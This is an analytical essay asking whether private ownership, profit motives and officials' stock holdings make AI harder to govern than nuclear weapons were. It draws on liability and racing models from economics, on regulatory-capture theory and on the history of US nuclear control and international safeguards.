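# Do corporate profit motives and political ties make AI harder to govern than nuclear weapons were?

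## The claim, and what it takes to govern a dangerous technology

Private companies build and sell the most capable artificial intelligence, whereas governments built the first nuclear weapons and have owned all nuclear weapons since. Still, people who write about governing AI, through laws, treaties and inspections that might keep it from doing great harm, often use the nuclear record as their guide. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) notes that analysts have compared AI to more than fifty things, and thinks the nuclear comparison has prevailed over the others. People who build AI make the comparison too. According to TIME's *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today’s AI Leaders*, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement in May 2023 that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Two years later, in *Superintelligence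 Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that states need a strategy for AI much as they once needed one for the bomb. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running an AI data company at the time.

David French, a conservative columnist, thinks the difference in ownership makes the present more frightening than the Cold War he grew up in. In the New York Times of 22 November 2026, he quoted a colleague who asked readers to imagine that era with the nuclear arsenal "totally controlled by the chief executives" of defence contractors. In this scenario, no elected government has a say, and some of the executives are erratic and show signs of megalomania. French also complained that the president, whom he calls the person "most capable of bringing these executives to heel", owns a good deal of Nvidia stock, according to Raw Story's *Trump scandal gets brutal spotlight as ex-Republican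 rips America's 'erratic' AI overlords* (2026), which quotes the column at length. Nvidia is the leading supplier of the specialised chips that train and run AI models.

The thought experiment is useful because it changes who owns the weapon without changing the weapon itself. A warhead in a contractor's warehouse would still be a heavy object that an inspector could count, and its makers would still need uranium or plutonium. Any alarm at the idea therefore comes from who is in charge. But AI differs from nuclear weapons in its technology as well as its ownership, and much of the difficulty of governing it may come from the technology.

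The picture also brings in whether leaders are erratic and whether they are elected, which have little to do with private ownership. Heads of state can be erratic too, and not all those with nuclear weapons were democratically elected. Stalin, for example, controlled the world's second nuclear arsenal. A fair comparison is with control by governments of every sort, including bad ones.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had already used nearly the same image to argue that the state would step in. In Situational Awareness' chapter *IV. The Project*, he asked readers to imagine leaving the atomic bomb to Uber, and concluded from the absurdity of the idea that the US government would never let a start-up develop superintelligence (AI much smarter than people). French instead uses the image to describe the present situation, and in late 2026 companies do still build the leading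 systems.

Versions of French's complaint come from several political directions. On the left, Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs and wants the state to seize the companies. Brands (2026), in *Nvidia's power is distorting America's AI strategy*, makes a foreign-policy argument, but grants that the United States cannot thrive geopolitically without its AI giants, which complicates the case for seizing or shrinking them.

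### The parts of the claim

French's complaint runs together four propositions, and any of them could be true without the others.

The least disputed point is that companies decide what to build and when to release it. Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, and the political scientist Graham Allison put this first among the differences between the two technologies. In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), they judged scientists at Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and a few smaller firms to be far ahead of anything comparable in government. These firms compete to build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Arms Control Today's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* treats the laboratories as powers in their own right, because their choices about whether and how to release a model can directly affect the risk from weapons of mass destruction.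 In mid-2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) still described oversight of this private work as minimal. It also imagines the US government taking over the work and proposes seven safety features for the government's project, suggesting that serious risks would remain under government ownership.

The next proposition is that companies earn more as the technology spreads. In theory, this is a sharp contrast with the bomb. A state that has nuclear weapons usually loses when another state gets them, and Kissinger and Allison trace the effort against proliferation to this interest, which Washington and Moscow shared. A company that sells models or chips gains a customer when the technology spreads. Kissinger and Allison conclude that when private firms trade risk against reward, "national interests are certain to be underweighted". "Certain" is too strong for an argument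 from incentives alone, but French already sees an example in Nvidia, and accuses Jensen Huang, who had by then resigned as its chief executive, of selling billions of dollars' worth of advanced technology to a firm whose main customer is close to China's armed forces.

French mentions that Elon Musk, who owns an AI company among others, spent nearly half a billion dollars to elect Republicans. Such spending is easy to establish, but influence is much harder, because it requires showing that a law or a vote would have gone differently without the money. The fear is regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators are steered towards the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public's. Capture can happen even when companies don't resist regulation. Dobie (2026) writes in *AI race needs human judgment and restraint* that the heads of Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and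 OpenAI are pleading for government limits on their own companies, which is evidence against the idea that the industry fights every rule. But Stoller (2026) argues in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* that such pleas are dangerous because they let the people who build AI decide how the state governs them. A request for rules is weak evidence either way unless we know which rules the companies asked for and who would bear the cost.

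The last case is officials who own shares. Lawyers say an official has a conflict of interest when the official's public decisions could affect their private gain, whether or not the prospect of gain changes those decisions. French cites a Washington Post report that put the president's Nvidia holding at between $13 million and $62 million. On that figure, the president has a conflict of interest because presidential decisions can change the value of the shares, but this doesn't show that owning them has influenced any decision.

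### Four tests of control

Whether any of this makes AI harder to govern depends on what governing requires. Governing a technology that could kill very large numbers of people involves four tests of control: whether an authority can see what others are building, whether it can stop them, whether rival states can agree on limits, and whether the overseer is independent of those it oversees.

Nuclear programmes are fairly easy to see. Intelligence agencies can notice large movements of reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists across borders without much difficulty, as an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) observes, and they have only a small number of nuclear states to watch. Under the safeguards system, the International Atomic Energy Agency also keeps accounts of nuclear material and inspects the sites that hold it, to check that nobody has diverted any to weapons.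 AI is harder to see. Kissinger and Allison say that its big advances happen in people's minds and that outsiders can hardly observe its deployment. They overstate the point a little, since they also say that only the United States and China have the mass computing capacity to train the most sophisticated models, and capacity on that scale fills large buildings. An inspector could find such a building but would have more trouble finding out what the chips inside it were computing.

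The power to stop a nuclear programme depends largely on the scarcity of fissile material, meaning enriched uranium or plutonium. Nobody can make a nuclear weapon without it, and because so little is available, governments have a chance to control who acquires it. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* finds no true counterpart in AI and names computing power as the closest. This is why so much of the argument about AI concerns export controls, the rules that require a government licence before listed goods or technology go to certain countries or buyers. A government can hold back a shipment of chips, but it has much less control over a finished model once the developer has posted it online for anyone to download. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article adds that some further training on dangerous data can easily and cheaply remove a model's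 built-in guardrails.

States also had to be able to restrain themselves, or at least their own officers. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* quotes US doctrine, which gives the president authority over nuclear operations. Engineers reinforced that authority with electronic locks that keep a weapon inert until someone enters the right code. Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies to the president because they too make enormous decisions as individuals. The harm from a released model, however, would come later and through other people's misuse of it. The comparison does not entirely favour the state, because public ownership put the bomb under government control but, in the United States, left the final choice to one person. Members of Congress have proposed bills to limit the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and most Americans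 tell pollsters that they are uncomfortable with one person holding it. Some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to decide.

Rival powers eventually reached many agreements on nuclear weapons, but progress was slow at first. In 1946 the United States offered to hand its weapons to an international authority, and the Soviet Union refused. The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty followed in 1968, and 186 countries have promised under it not to build nuclear arsenals. Treaties on missile defences, launchers and intermediate-range missiles came between 1972 and 1987. Nobody has exploded a nuclear weapon outside a test since 1945, and *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) partly credits this system of control. The paper blames today's weak export controls and inadequate AI safety rules on the decline of the West and the rise of China. It treats private companies as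 one more place to which military power has spread, a much smaller role than French gives them.

The nearest equivalent for AI is an understanding reached in late 2024 between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that AI should never have the power to decide on a nuclear launch. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits five years of unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts with laying the groundwork. The promise was also easy to make if AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* is right that no political leader would hand the most important decision of his life to a machine anyway. It cost companies no sales, whereas limits on what they may build would cost them a good deal. The National Institute for Public Policy doubts that such limits could work at all, for reasons that don't depend on who owns the American companies. It argues that negotiators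 can count and cap weapons, but AI is a general-purpose capability and the contest is over the industrial inputs to it. It adds that China, being behind, gains whenever everyone else slows down.

French's remark about the president bears directly on the test of independence, and the nuclear record is no model for meeting it. From 1947 to 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) owned, promoted and regulated nuclear technology in the United States. An agency responsible for making a technology succeed is a poor judge of whether to restrain it, even if none of its staff owns shares. With AI, the president invests in Nvidia, which needs his administration's licences to sell its best chips to China. Money is not the only tie between them. *Trump’s Big Bet on Jensen Huang* (Spiering, 2026) describes a close relationship with Huang that increasingly underpins the president's economic vision. A president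 who held no stock but had staked his economic record on Nvidia might decide every licence the same way, which makes it hard to blame the shares.

### What "harder" could mean

"Harder to govern" has at least three meanings, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

"Harder to govern" can mean slower to reach agreement. By that measure, AI compares rather well with nuclear weapons. The nonproliferation treaty came 23 years after Hiroshima, while Biden and Xi reached their understanding about two years after ChatGPT appeared. But their agreement was far smaller, and the time taken to reach agreement may be the wrong measure. Kissinger and Allison argue that arms control had decades to develop, while AI spreads too fast for lengthy negotiations, so what matters on their view is how much time is left before the technology is everywhere.

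"Harder to govern" can also mean that rules are easier to evade. This is probably true of AI, largely because of the nature of the technology. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) compares AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, which have countless civilian uses, and calls a complete ban on military AI unlikely. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists counts tens of firms and countries working on the technology. Private industry partly explains that number. But a thief could copy a model as easily from a government laboratory as from a company, and AI would still have civilian uses if a ministry had paid for the research.

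The remaining meaning is that politics blocks control more often, as when legislators drop a bill, officials grant a licence against advice, or a regulator that could act does not. If French is right, the effects of profit and political ties should appear here. But this evidence is also the hardest to interpret, because bills fail for many reasons and officials who favour an industry may sincerely think it good for the country.

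Most information about officials' stakes in AI comes from the United States, where senior officials must by law disclose their holdings. Chinese leaders disclose nothing comparable. American conflicts of interest look worse than Chinese ones partly because people can see them. Public records don't show whether the officials who oversee Baidu or Alibaba are any more independent of those companies than the president is of Nvidia.

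## Economic theory: how profit and private stakes could weaken control

Most of the economics behind French's complaint predates the AI industry. It gives reasons to expect trouble when private owners handle a dangerous technology or when the officials overseeing them hold shares, though some of these reasons also apply to governments.

### Harm that falls on other people

A company deciding whether to take a precaution weighs the cost against the losses the precaution would save it. If courts made companies pay for all the harm they caused, profit would give them good reason to be careful. But a court can't collect more than a company has. Shavell (1986) explains in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that leaves them owing $100,000 like one that leaves them owing $30,000, because either way they lose everything. In Shavell's main example, an electricity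 company with assets of $100 million may build a nuclear reactor that could do billions of dollars of damage, because $100 million is the most it can lose.

Some invented numbers show how this might work for AI. Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of harm. Society's expected loss (the probability times the size of the harm) is $100 billion. The company can lose only what it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $5 billion. If a precaution costing $20 billion would remove the risk, society should want the company to take it. But a company that cared only about profit would refuse, because it would be spending $20 billion to save at most $5 billion.

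The company may also take on projects that nobody should. If a project was worth $30 billion and had an expected harm of $100 billion that no precaution could reduce, the company would still go ahead, because its own expected loss would be only $5 billion.

On this argument, richer companies are safer. A company worth $2 trillion would break even on the precaution, and some technology companies have been worth more than that, so breaking up the giants could leave the pieces with less reason to be careful. (A company's market value would probably collapse after a disaster, however, so a court might find much less to seize.)

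Shavell finds the problem less severe under a negligence rule, where a company pays for harm only if it failed to take proper care, than under strict liability, where it pays for any harm it causes. Suppose a cheaper precaution costs $4 billion and halves the risk. Under strict liability, the company would refuse it because it cuts expected liability by only $2.5 billion. Under negligence, the company would take it if courts counted it as proper care, because it would then remove the full $5 billion of expected liability. But the company would refuse the $20 billion precaution under either rule, and judges would have to know what proper care means for a technology that its own makers are still learning about.

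Companies that can't pay for the harm they might do have little reason to buy insurance. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on somebody else. A government could make insurance compulsory, and the company would then pay for the whole expected harm through its premium. Whether it also took more care would depend on what the insurer could observe. An insurer can easily check that a power station has installed a safety device, but can't easily tell how well it trains its operators. If the premium stays the same however the company behaves, a fully insured company may take less care than an uninsured one with its own money at stake. An insurer of AI would need $10 trillion to cover the losses, and would have as much trouble as an arms inspector in finding out what a company's chips were doing.

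Shavell considers other remedies, including safety regulation and criminal penalties. The threat of prison can influence a manager when the threat of bankruptcy doesn't. Safety rules work directly, but their effectiveness depends on how well the regulator understands the danger. Even a company that obeys them still has too much reason to go ahead with a risky project.

### Racing

Even a company that could pay for any damage has a reason to hurry if a rival might build powerful AI first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal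 to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team receives 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team receives 1 minus its "enmity", a number between 0 and 1. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, even their own. A team that slightly reduces its safety is more likely to win, which matters more to it the more hostile it is to its rivals. It is also more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. This added risk matters less to each team as the number of teams grows, because each is then less likely to win. Every team reduces its safety until the benefit of a better chance of winning is balanced by the added risk of disaster. The result is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do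 better by changing only its own choice. The level of safety is then µ/(en), where e is enmity, n is the number of teams and µ is the top of the range of possible capabilities. When µ is large, skill affects the result more than reducing safety does. If µ/(en) is 1 or more, every team is completely safe.

With µ set at 1, two teams with an enmity of 1 each choose a safety level of one half, so there is a 50% chance of disaster. Five such teams would face an 80% chance. The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive for better-informed teams usually give a higher risk:

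| Chance of disaster when µ = 1 | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Knowledge is dangerous here because a team that knows it is weak can compensate by cutting corners on safety, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind will do the same. Nobody has measured µ or enmity for the AI industry, so the table shows the direction of each effect but not the size of the real risk.

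Adding teams can occasionally make the race safer. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters a great deal, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. But the risk is already small in such cases. With enmity at 0.5 and µ at 4, going from two teams to five lowers it from about 4.7% to 4.0%.

The result about knowledge complicates the first test of control, whether an authority can see what others are building. Inspections help the authority, but rivals who learn the findings may race harder. A later model, in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), softens this conclusion. In it, states that learn about their rivals may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. On balance, the modeled race is safer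 when everyone's capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own, except where a small lead is nearly enough to decide the winner.

A race can also last many rounds, with the teams learning as they go. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can each deploy a technology now or wait until they understand it better. The most powerful version a state can build gives it the best chance of winning but also the highest chance of a disaster that hurts both sides. A weaker version is safer because the state understands it better.

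Closely matched rivals are dangerous in this model, but the most dangerous moment depends on how hostile they are. If hostility is moderate, the trailing state holds back until it catches up, and the risk rises when it does. If hostility is high, the trailing state takes the risk if its technology is already good enough to win. The danger is then greater when it is slightly behind than when the two are level, because a state that has caught up can get the same performance from a version it understands better. Stafford and colleagues compare this to a running race, in which the runner most tempted to take a short cut is behind but still close enough to win.

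In this model, safety research can also backfire. In one numerical example with fairly low hostility, both states always deploy their most powerful version when each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of disaster. Between 17% and 20%, the state that is behind holds back, and above 20% the leader can wait too. Reducing the risk of an attempt from 21% to 16% would therefore make each attempt safer but the whole race more dangerous, although a big enough improvement would lower the total risk again. Very hostile states often take the risk already, so better safety is more likely to help them. Reducing hostility never raises the modelled risk, but helping one side catch up can.

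### Capture

A law that forced every company to take the same precautions could deal with much of this, if legislators passed it. In the invented example, a law requiring the $20 billion precaution would save the company $5 billion, leaving it $15 billion worse off. The public would gain $100 billion, or $12.50 for each of eight billion people. The company could spend billions on lobbying to block the law and still come out ahead, while hardly anyone would give up a day's work to campaign for a gain of $12.50.

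In *collective action*, a dictionary entry on the theory he first published in 1965, Olson (2008) points out that people who campaign for a shared benefit spend their own time and money but receive only a share of the result. If two large firms would gain equally from a tax loophole, each gets half of whatever its lobbying achieves, whereas one person in a group of a million gets a millionth. The others benefit whether or not they helped, so everyone has a reason to leave the work to somebody else. This applies even to people who think AI might kill them, since their stake is enormous but one more letter to Congress is unlikely to change the outcome. Olson notes that in no major country do most consumers belong to an organisation that works mainly for consumers.

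Large groups can organise if they offer members something that outsiders don't get, as professional associations do with journals and referrals. By Olson's reasoning, someone who cares far more than everyone else may act alone, so one rich donor could pay for a safety campaign that millions of mildly worried people would never fund.

The economist George Stigler tried to explain why politicians listen to the groups that, in Olson's account, manage to organise. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that voters choose rarely and have to judge a politician on everything at once. If a rule harms each of them slightly, it isn't worth their while to find out about it. A political party needs votes and money, and an industry can supply both. A legislator who turns down ten large industries can expect all ten to support a more obliging successor. Stigler concluded that "as a rule,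 regulation is acquired by the industry", which benefits most from it.

Stigler's best evidence concerned trucks. In the early 1930s every American state limited their size and weight, supposedly to protect the roads. States with better roads did have looser limits, but limits were also tighter in states where railway journeys were short and trucks competed most with trains. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. Stigler admitted that his other test, on when states began to license occupations such as barbers and dentists, gave much weaker results.

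In Stigler's theory, established firms often want regulation because it can keep out newcomers. Some AI executives ask for limits on their own companies, and Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* suggests that the largest firms want rules at least partly because friendly ones would raise their competitors' costs. Such a rule could also make people safer. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the example of American drug testing, which big companies can afford much more easily than small ones. Similarly, an AI licence that kept out newcomers might be bad for customers but good for everyone's safety, because fewer teams would be in the race. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) sensibly argues that regulation is sometimes, but not always, worse than the problem it addresses, so each rule needs its own examination.

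An industry normally has to do something for the politicians it wants to influence, such as donating to their campaigns, but an official who owns shares gains whenever the company does, without any deal. Tahoun and van Lent (2016), in *The Personal Wealth Interests of Politicians and the Stabilization of Financial Markets*, looked for this effect in the votes on the American bank bailout of 2008. Members of the House of Representatives were almost 60% more likely to support the bailout when the crisis had reduced their own wealth. People who buy bank shares may already believe that banks are important, so the researchers compared current shareholders with members who had sold their shares before the crisis. Only current holdings were associated with votes for the bailout. Members' votes were also associated with the returns on their spouses' pension plans, which the members could hardly control.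 This is fairly good evidence that money mattered, though Tahoun and van Lent urge caution because beliefs and investments are hard to separate.

Peterson and Grose (2020), in *The Private Interests of Public Officials*, found a similar pattern in five House votes on deregulation and bailouts between 1999 and 2008. They expect private financial interests to have more influence on complicated subjects, where voters have no settled opinion and can't easily hold anyone to account. Licences for AI chips seem to be one such subject. But Peterson and Grose also cite a 1983 study that found no direct link between farm investments and votes on agriculture, so the effect may not be universal.

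These legislators each had one vote among 435 and could rarely settle anything alone. A president who decides whether Nvidia may sell to China could move its share price alone. Given the range French cited for the president's holding, each 1% rise in the price would be worth between $130,000 and $620,000. The theory implies that such a gain would give a president an incentive to favor decisions that raise the price, but not that this incentive would outweigh other reasons.

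### How companies differ from states

Neither race model includes a profit motive that applies to companies but not governments. Armstrong and colleagues give the winner the same payoff whether it comes from sales or from military supremacy. Stafford and colleagues model a race between states, and their opening example is the atomic bomb. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller calculated that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and destroy all complex life. He was wrong, but some worry remained until the first test in 1945. The US government had no shareholders pressing it, but it went ahead with the test after years of work driven partly by fear of a German bomb, and then began an arms race with the Soviet Union.

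Governments also put other people at risk without paying for it. A nuclear war could kill people in neutral countries, and no court could force the responsible states to compensate them. Nationalising the AI companies would therefore not remove the temptation to race or the risk of harm that nobody can pay for.

Profit could still make a race worse by bringing in more teams. Just Security reports that industry released all but three of the dozens of significant machine-learning models in Stanford's count for 2022, whereas universities released most such models in 2014. Private investment had grown eighteenfold since 2013. But companies are probably less hostile to one another than the superpowers were, since a beaten country's citizens may lose much more than the money a beaten company's owners lose. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when nobody knows any team's capability, the risk for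 a given µ depends only on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity. Ten teams with an enmity of 0.2 are exactly as dangerous as two with an enmity of 1. So theory doesn't clearly show that companies race more recklessly than governments.

The clearer difference, which Kissinger and Allison pointed to, is that companies gain customers as the technology spreads. The race models leave this out because a team gains nothing by selling its technology to the losers. The prospect of more customers gives a company a reason to oppose export controls even if it isn't racing anyone.

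Companies also need investors, who can lose only what they put in but have no limit on what they can gain. Investors may therefore welcome a gamble that would be terrible for society, for the same reason that Shavell's electricity company builds its reactor. The need for capital can also change an organisation that set out to avoid commercial pressure. Just Security reports that OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and adopted a "capped-profit" structure a little over three years later so that it could spend more on computing and staff. According to the same article, international organisations are badly suited to dealing directly with private companies and often oppose doing so. A treaty on AI might therefore have to bind companies that had no part in negotiating it.

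But the profit motive can also make a company careful, provided it can afford to pay for the harm. If the invented company had a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage, rather than $10 trillion, it would bear the whole expected loss of $100 million and would want any precaution that removed the risk for less than that. An insurer that could check its precautions would charge it less for taking them. Customers may also leave a company whose product hurts them, though they have less reason to leave one whose product hurts strangers. Governments that build weapons have no customers to lose and no premiums to pay, and courts often shield their military decisions from lawsuits, so a company may well be more careful than a government about ordinary accidents. Liability and insurance give a company much less reason for care when the possible damage is many times what it is worth, although executives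 who expected to die in the disaster would still want to prevent it.

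## The nuclear record: what state ownership controlled and where it failed

From 1946 to 1964, no American company could own the material for a nuclear bomb. In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, Congress gave all the country's fissile material to the new civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and promised to compensate anyone who lost property. The AEC also owned every plant that could make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Companies could run these plants under contract, but they had to accept frequent inspections and needed permission to subcontract. Researchers and doctors could borrow fissile material, though never enough for a weapon. Traders in raw uranium also needed a licence for all but trivial amounts.

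Under a similar law for AI, the government would own every large data centre and every advanced chip, and researchers would have to borrow a few chips at a time.

Congress controlled knowledge as strictly as material. The Act restricted all information about making nuclear weapons or fissile material unless the AEC decided that publishing it would be safe. Lawyers came to call such information "born secret" because it was restricted from the moment somebody thought of it. Anyone who passed it on intending to injure the United States could be sentenced to death if a jury recommended it. Nobody could patent an invention that was useful only for nuclear weapons, and inventors had to report such ideas to the AEC. Even Britain, which had helped develop the bomb, lost American cooperation (Knight-Boyle, 2025, *All the King's Weapons*). AI companies, by contrast, mostly decide for themselves what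 to reveal about their models. They also choose which models to train and which risks to accept, according to Allison in *The National Insecurity of AI*.

Within the United States, the Act did very well at ensuring that an authority could stop a programme. No American company ever built its own bomb, and the AEC could make weapons only with the president's express consent, which it had to obtain at least once a year. A president could therefore have ended production by not renewing that consent.

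State ownership may deserve less credit than it seems to, however. According to the text on CustomsMobile, in 1964 Congress allowed private companies to own nuclear material but kept the government's powers to regulate the material, the plants that made or used it, and any exports. Electricity companies have owned reactor fuel since then, and none has acquired nuclear weapons. Licences and inspections were apparently enough to control them. This is only partial evidence about the effects of private ownership, because the government kept the weapons and most reactor fuel is too weakly enriched for a bomb.

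### Who could order a strike

State ownership of the bombs left open who in the government could order their use. The secretary of war approved the order to attack Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and President Harry Truman had little to do with it. Leslie Groves, the general in charge of building the bomb, later described Truman's part as "a decision not to upset the existing plans". Truman took control only on 10 August 1945, the day after Nagasaki, when the Army's chief of staff told Groves not to release another bomb over Japan without the president's express authority.

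The 1946 Atomic Energy Act gave the Atomic Energy Commission custody of finished weapons and let the president transfer them to the armed forces. President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* notes that the Act contains nothing about their use. In May 1948 the secretary of the Army was still asking whether the military chiefs could use atomic weapons on their own initiative. That September the National Security Council, a committee of senior officials that advises the president, adopted the rule that the president decides whether to use them. Two years later the White House claimed that this rule was law. President and the Bomb's *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman* finds no statute to support the claim, while the Congressional Research Service derives the power from the president's constitutional role as commander in chief.

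Truman relied on physical custody as well as rules. The first weapons had no locks, so whoever held one could set it off, and he told his defence secretary that he didn't want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to use one. At a meeting in July 1948, the head of the AEC argued against giving the military custody, according to a record published by the National Security Archive. Truman said he would keep responsibility for using the bomb, but he put off the decision on custody. Shortly afterwards he decided to leave the weapons with the AEC, and he never let the armed forces hold more than nine complete ones, which went to Guam from 1951.

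His successor, Dwight Eisenhower, gradually reversed this policy because newer weapons were harder to store in separate parts and the military wanted to respond quickly. By January 1961 the armed forces held about 90% of more than 18,000 weapons, and some commanders had advance permission to use them in certain circumstances. The government still owned the weapons, but far more people now had physical access to them.

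In 1962, almost seventeen years after Hiroshima, John F. Kennedy ordered locks for all the nuclear weapons that the United States had sent, or would send, to NATO commands in Europe (White House, *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*). American officials feared that an ally might seize a weapon or that someone might make "a psychotic attempt to fire one", according to the National Security Archive. The computer scientist Bellovin (2004) thinks allies were the original worry.

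The chief executive of an AI company can order a model's release without a code, a second agency's cooperation or a president's consent. But the harm from a release would come through other people's use of the model, so the closer nuclear counterpart is distributing fissile material. The AEC could distribute only small amounts and had to recall them from anyone who broke its safety rules, whereas a company can't recall a model that other people have downloaded.

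### Spies and accidents

The US government's strict secrecy around the atomic bomb failed almost immediately. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist who worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium weapon. He spied out of communist conviction, with no corporate profit motive. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a close copy of the American one.

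Although Fuchs passed on these secrets before the 1946 Act took effect, he worked inside a military project with guards, censors and background checks. A government can forbid its scientists to sell or publish their work, but it still has to trust them not to leak it, and the same would be true at a nationalised AI company.

Governments also came close to disaster with weapons still in their possession. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One went through most of the steps that would have armed it in an attack. An engineer at a government weapons laboratory later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported American missiles that didn't exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had to guess that the alarm was false.

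Control over the launch codes wasn't perfect either. Bill Clinton reportedly lost his for months. After a gunman shot Ronald Reagan in 1981, hospital staff threw away the clothes that held his code card, and the FBI found it in a hospital bin. A lost card alone can't launch a missile, but these incidents show how much an elaborate system depended on the president keeping track of a card.

The worst risks came from decisions that leaders made deliberately. Allison recalls that Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. Nobody can check that estimate, but if it was even roughly right, two governments with full control over their weapons took a gamble at least as reckless as any in the economic models of corporate risk.

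### The Baruch Plan

American ownership gave Washington no power over other countries' nuclear programmes. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States at the United Nations, proposed an international authority that would own or manage the dangerous parts of atomic energy and inspect the rest. It would punish violators, and no country could veto its own punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

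The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with a ban and the destruction of existing weapons first and controls later. Each proposal required one side to trust the other. Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet territory to inspectors while only the Americans had the bomb, and the Soviet plan would have disarmed the Americans before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building.

*The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (Trager 2022) attributes the failure of the first serious attempt to control the bomb to Moscow's refusal to accept strict monitoring and sanctions. That is fair but incomplete, because Moscow was also being asked to accept a period of American monopoly. By May 1948 the UN commission handling the talks saw no point in continuing. It concluded that agreement on atomic energy depended on cooperation in "broader fields of policy", which hardly existed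 by then. The attempt failed mainly because Washington and Moscow distrusted each other, and it is hard to see how the ownership of the factories could have changed that.

### Counting material and missiles

Governments settled for something more modest in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them but promised to work towards disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire any, and in return were allowed access to peaceful nuclear technology. Trager observes that arms control generally doesn't happen when it limits the power of the powerful, and this treaty placed much heavier restrictions on weaker countries.

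The International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards require governments without nuclear weapons to report how much nuclear material they have and where it is. Inspectors then check these reports against what they find. If a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200 and ships out 150, it should have 550 left. If the inspectors find only 540, somebody must explain the missing 10, which matters because the agency treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb.

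Measurement errors can produce a gap even if nobody has stolen anything. An error of 1% on 550 kilograms is 5.5 kilograms, less than a bomb's worth. At a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms a year, a 1% error would be 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore can't rely on the sums alone. They also use cameras and seals to detect tampering between visits, and check that the building matches the plans the government gave them.

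All this works only at sites inspectors know about. The original system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections, which led governments to strengthen the system. Many have since signed an additional agreement that makes it easier for inspectors to visit suspicious places. The agency still depends heavily on tips from national intelligence services, which have the spies and satellites it lacks.

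The United States and the Soviet Union had a different task, because both already had bombs. They mostly counted the missiles, submarines and bombers that would deliver them, which are much bigger than warheads. Under their first agreements, in 1972, each side simply watched the other's launchers by satellite. From 1987 they also exchanged lists of weapons and sent inspectors to check them. New START, the last of these treaties, which the two countries signed in 2010, provided for 18 inspections a year and an exchange of data every six months, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*

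Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest versions of these systems, and says they detected the few known attempts at serious cheating. Undiscovered violations wouldn't appear in this record, so it may slightly overstate how well the systems worked. Each strong system grew out of a weaker one. Inspectors checked research reactors before they checked a country's whole nuclear industry, and intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Baker thinks this gradual approach could help with AI chips too, if engineers can find ways to inspect them without exposing secrets.

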